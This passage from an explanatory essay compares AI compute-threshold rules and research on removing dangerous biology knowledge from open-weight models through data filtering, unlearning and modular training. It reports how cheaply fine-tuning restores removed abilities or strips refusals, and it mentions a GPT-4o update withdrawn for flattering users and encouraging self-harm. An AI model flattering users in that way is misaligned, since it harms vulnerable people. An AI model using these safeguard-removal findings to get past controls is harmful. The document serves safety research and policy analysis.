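| Line | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ operations |
| Who can change it | The European Commission, unless the European Parliament or the Council of member governments objects | The state legislature, by passing a new law |
| Regular review | No fixed date; the Commission must act "when necessary" | The Department of Technology makes recommendations every year, the first by 1 January 2027 |
| Time needed | Three months for objections, which can become six, after the Commission has drafted and adopted the change | Usually a legislative session, with the new law taking effect the following January |

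There was no public sign by early October 2026 that either figure had changed. California's first recommendations were not yet due. The EU's figure had been law for more than two years. If efficiency improved threefold each year, the compute needed for a given ability would fall to about a ninth in two years.

The EU's procedure is faster because the Commission does not need a new law. If California's legislature waited for the first recommendations and acted on them in 2027, the change would normally take effect in January 2028, two years after SB 53 did. Heim and Koessler wanted officials to examine the American order's threshold at least every couple of months. The Secretary of Commerce could update that threshold without going to Congress, so it was the easiest of the three to revise. It was also the easiest to abolish, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

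Even with a quick procedure for changing the threshold, officials would still have to decide whether to raise or lower it. To keep covering models with a given ability, they would have to lower it as training became more efficient. But they might want to raise it if models just above it proved harmless, or if too many developers crossed it to supervise. Heim and Koessler accept that efficiency gains can support either choice, because they reduce the computing power needed for a given ability and also put that ability within reach of start-ups and universities that would struggle to comply.

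The AI Act gives conflicting guidance on whether to raise or lower its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. It tells the Commission to take account of "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Algorithmic improvements suggest a lower threshold, because they make models trained with the same amount of compute more capable, while more efficient hardware only makes that compute cheaper. But the Act also says that the threshold should reflect the state of the art, and it defines the abilities it is concerned with by comparison with the most advanced models. As those models take more compute, that definition suggests a higher threshold. By following it, the Commission could stop examining models that are just as capable as those it worried about in 2024.

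## Attempts to remove dangerous abilities from open AI models

Some AI researchers are trying something close to denaturing. They want developers to be able to publish models that do most useful work but lack particular knowledge, such as knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon. In experiments so far, they have kept much of the targeted knowledge out of fairly small models, with little loss of other abilities. But restoring the knowledge has taken little computing, in some cases less than $100 worth.

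### Why publishing a model raises the problem

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can run and alter it. A company that keeps the parameters private can screen questions and answers, ban users and withdraw a model that turns out badly. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The company could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released that August. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that gpt-oss-120b had more than three million downloads a month and that there is no reliable way to stop people using the copies they already have.

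Users of an open model can switch off any filter outside it. They can also change the model itself, usually by fine-tuning, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of chosen text. People have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight models to disable their safeguards. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make the work laborious enough. The consultants of 1946 had similarly accepted that a government could remove a denaturant, and relied on the work being slow and easy to notice.

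Open models also have benefits. Outside researchers can study them closely, and their availability prevents a few companies from controlling the technology. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months, so a dangerous ability that appears in a closed model could reach an open one within about a year.

### How to leave an ability out

A language model picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text. Data filtering removes dangerous documents from that collection so that the model never learns from them. Unlearning trains a finished model to do badly on the dangerous subject while keeping its other abilities. Researchers can also try to make a model tamper-resistant by training it in a way that slows later fine-tuning on that subject.

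Unlearning is probably the closest of these to denaturing, since the dangerous knowledge often seems to stay in the parameters and the extra training only suppresses it. That would explain why unlearning is so easy to reverse. Researchers could undo the methods available in 2025 with at most a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, where each step adjusts the parameters once. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues therefore tried filtering the training data instead in *Deep Ignorance* (2025).

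### The Deep Ignorance experiment

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology. It removed about 8 percent of the documents in the main stage of training, many of them harmless. A more selective version, which had a small AI classifier review suspicious documents, used less than 1 percent as much computing as the training.

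The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless biology related to weapons. They did not test whether the models could help to make one. On the original set of questions, someone who always picked the longest answer would have scored 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a version in which the model could not compare the answers. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and they showed no measurable loss on tests of unrelated abilities.

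O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of biology papers, over 10,000 steps. The models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models whose safeguards had been added after training. But the researchers did not consider this a large amount in absolute terms, because anyone who could manage 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more at little extra cost. They expected good data to be harder to get. An earlier team had spent more than $200,000 assembling the test questions and papers the researchers used, and truly dangerous material might be even harder to collect.

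They also mixed false biology into the training text, the most literal equivalent of a denaturant. This did not work, and the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps by making the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues disputed the main result in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They reported that the filtered model's advantage over the unfiltered one could disappear in their tests. Those tests were much shorter than the original ones, so they weaken the claim but do not settle whether it is true.

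The models were also weak. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered version got half the biology questions right. By the usual approximation, training each model took about 2 × 10²² FLOP, less than 1/400 of the EU's compute threshold. The same filter might not work as well on a model large enough to concern regulators.

### Anthropic's filter and OpenAI's worst case

Anthropic reported a smaller effect in August 2025. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then compared models trained on the filtered and unfiltered data. Filtering lowered the score on a test of harmful knowledge from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Random guessing would score 25 percent, so filtering cut the margin above guessing by a third. The researchers found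 no significant loss on tests of useful abilities.

The reduction from 33.7 to 30.8 percent is modest, and the unfiltered model knew little to begin with. The work also showed that it is hard to judge a filter in advance, since the classifier that did best on artificial examples made the results slightly worse when the researchers added it as a second check on real training data. They did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the lost knowledge, leaving that for future work.

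OpenAI tested how dangerous a capable attacker could make gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They removed the model's refusals of dangerous requests and trained it further in biology and cybersecurity. The altered model did slightly better than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, on one of the company's four biology tests and worse on the other three. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High" capability, the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

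OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) cites two findings in support of the release. The company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model did not reach "High" in biology or cybersecurity. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored at or near the altered model's level. Wallace and colleagues had not given the other models the same extra training, so their comparison probably overstated how much the release added.

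OpenAI had also filtered the pretraining data for hazardous biosecurity knowledge and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way, and found no substantial difference in biology. Casper and colleagues count this as a case where filtering did not work. But the comparison mainly tested the halving, which still left a great deal of biology in the training data, so it provides little evidence about the filter for hazardous text.

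Outsiders cannot easily fill that gap. In August 2025 O'Brien and colleagues noted that no leading developer had given precise details of what it filtered or how it judged the result. Stella Biderman, who came up with the idea for the Deep Ignorance study, called the companies "incredibly secretive" in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). She attributed the secrecy to competition and worries about copyright. Readers of a model card, much like readers of the 1946 report, can therefore see the claim but not the facts behind it.

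### The experiments of 2026

Several teams have since tried to make removal more precise or longer lasting. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models were too small to have dangerous abilities. Their largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. With document filtering, the fraction was only about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on medical examination questions and lost a little ability in biology.

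The figure of 7,000 measures how little medicine the model had learned, not how hard the model would be to teach. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models on medical papers, the token-filtered one needed about 13 times as much text to catch up as a model protected by unlearning.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further by suppressing medical knowledge throughout pretraining. Every 50 steps, they added a step that trained the model to predict medical text badly. The table shows how much medical text it took to restore each of their models to the level of an unfiltered one. The last column assumes about 20 tokens of original training per parameter, the ratio they used.

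| Protection in a model of about 1 billion parameters | Text needed to undo it | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million tokens | 0.0005 percent |
| Filtering, then unlearning | 0.15 million tokens | 0.0007 percent |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.23 million tokens | 0.001 percent |
| Filtering, with suppression during training | 2.09 million tokens | 0.01 percent |

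Restoring the models' medical knowledge took 20 times longer after suppression than after filtering alone, and this advantage grew with model size. Yet two million tokens is only about 1.5 million words, or perhaps fifteen books. A small model has little medical knowledge to restore, so a large one would presumably need more text. Suppression also did somewhat more damage than document filtering to the models' knowledge of biology, the subject closest to medicine that Glarou and Jaggi wanted to keep.

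Another approach lets a developer keep a dangerous ability and remove it when necessary. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 5 billion parameters with separate modules for subjects such as virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. Removing a module had nearly the same effect as filtering its subject out of the training data. A developer could publish the model without the module and offer the full version only to vetted users, much as the Atomic Development Authority would have kept pure material for itself and leased out the rest. The reduced model withstood fine-tuning better than one protected by unlearning, but the test used only about half a million tokens. Roland and colleagues expect an attacker with more data or computing power to recover some of the ability.

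Developers usually publish specialised biological models openly, and some already filter their training data. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained such models without proteins from viruses. The models became worse at tasks involving viral proteins but stayed about as good at others. The effect was stronger in larger models, but restoring the lost performance in the largest, a 3-billion-parameter model, cost less than $80 in computing time. Maiwald and colleagues also estimated that someone who already had suitable text could reverse the filtering in Deep Ignorance for less than $100.

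### How the two cases compare

The consultants expected denatured fuel to work in reactors with no essential loss, and for uranium this was largely right. Filtered AI models also lose little on tests of general ability. The loss falls mainly on people who work legitimately in the removed subject. Someone who runs a power reactor does not need weapon-grade uranium, but a vaccine researcher may need much of the same virology as a weapon maker. In cybersecurity, attack and defence are so closely related that Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can separate them.

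Filtering also seems to work better at removing dangerous knowledge than at preventing bad behaviour. Other researchers found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into misbehaving. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the difference arises because a model needs precise facts to help with a weapon but not to be abusive.

The two cases differ most in the time and work needed for reversal. In April 1946 the twelve scientists expected a violator without a separation plant to need one to three years. In the AI experiments, one or two chips could do the computing in less than a day. A larger share of the total work is also done beforehand in the AI case. Enriching natural uranium to reactor fuel accounts for 69 percent of the work of making it weapon-grade. If 300 million tokens are enough to restore a Deep Ignorance model, its original training accounts for more than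 99.9 percent of the total computing.

These figures leave out the cost of the text, which O'Brien and colleagues think could be tens of thousands of dollars, and they think preparing it could need expert help. For viral proteins the data costs very little, because most of the sequences are in public databases. The experiments restored scores on stand-in tests, which don't prove that a model can help make a weapon. Nobody has published a comparable figure for a model as large as today's best, but Maiwald and colleagues found that the cost rose with model size and might become a substantial obstacle for much larger models.

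Reversal is a bigger problem for AI models than for denatured uranium because a restored model can be copied. A government that wanted to enrich denatured uranium would have to process every kilogram, and its neighbours would gain nothing from its work. Someone who restores an ability to a model needs to do it only once, and can then post the result for people with no technical skill to download. Even if restoring the ability cost a million dollars, that expense would protect the public only until one person who had paid it shared the model.

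Outsiders would be unlikely to notice if someone restored a model's dangerous abilities. Removing a denaturant was expected to require a conspicuous separation plant, but fine-tuning needs no special building, and businesses routinely do it for ordinary reasons. Nobody can centrally monitor all the copies of an open model. Outsiders might learn of a restored model if someone published it, but that would be too late to serve as a warning.

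A user may not need to alter the model, because they can give it the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models biology questions along with a passage containing the answer, and the models did well. Adding a safeguard that disrupted the models' handling of dangerous biology helped against this, but nothing they tested withstood supplied information combined with fine-tuning. They point out that if a search tool can find the dangerous text, a person could find it too, so the model adds less. The model might still help a novice understand the text, but the experiment did not measure this.

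Filtering also does not restrain anyone who can get an unfiltered model of the same quality, just as denaturing does not restrain anyone with another source of the unaltered material. Maiwald and colleagues see more promise in controlling the data. Their models became good at predicting a particular family of viruses only when trained on proteins from that family, not from other viruses. If that holds more widely, keeping a few dangerous datasets private could limit what new models learn and make it harder to restore the abilities missing from filtered ones.

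### One layer, or a reason to publish?

O'Brien and colleagues present filtering as a promising "layer of defense" to combine with others. On this reading, filtering would be worthwhile even without stopping everyone, because it would deter people who lack the text, skill or patience to restore an ability, and it requires little of the developer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists filters and tamper-resistant unlearning as research priorities, alongside worldwide screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Such screening complements filtering because it would still work after someone had restored a model, provided that they had to order DNA from a company that checks.

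The other reading is that developers and officials will call a release safe because the model lacks a dangerous ability. The consultants made a similar mistake when they relied on a claim about denatured material to decide who could hold it. A developer's own attacks can show only that a safeguard has survived those attacks. O'Brien and colleagues say that stronger methods would probably elicit more dangerous abilities from their models. If someone finds such a method after release, the developer cannot recall the model.

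OpenAI's worst-case study is a better basis for a decision because OpenAI tested the model after altering it. Nuclear inspectors similarly count plutonium without discounting it for its plutonium-240 content. By this standard, a filter matters only if it still makes a difference after an attacker has modified the model. But the result depends on the methods OpenAI had in 2025, and attackers can apply later methods to the same parameters for as long as copies exist.

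The comparison with models already in circulation has a different weakness, because each release raises the level against which developers judge the next. In outside tests, the altered gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher on average than DeepSeek's R1, an earlier open-weight model, when R1 could search the web, and the next developer can compare its model with gpt-oss. The comparison is still a reasonable argument for any single release, since withholding a model achieves little if an open model of similar ability exists.
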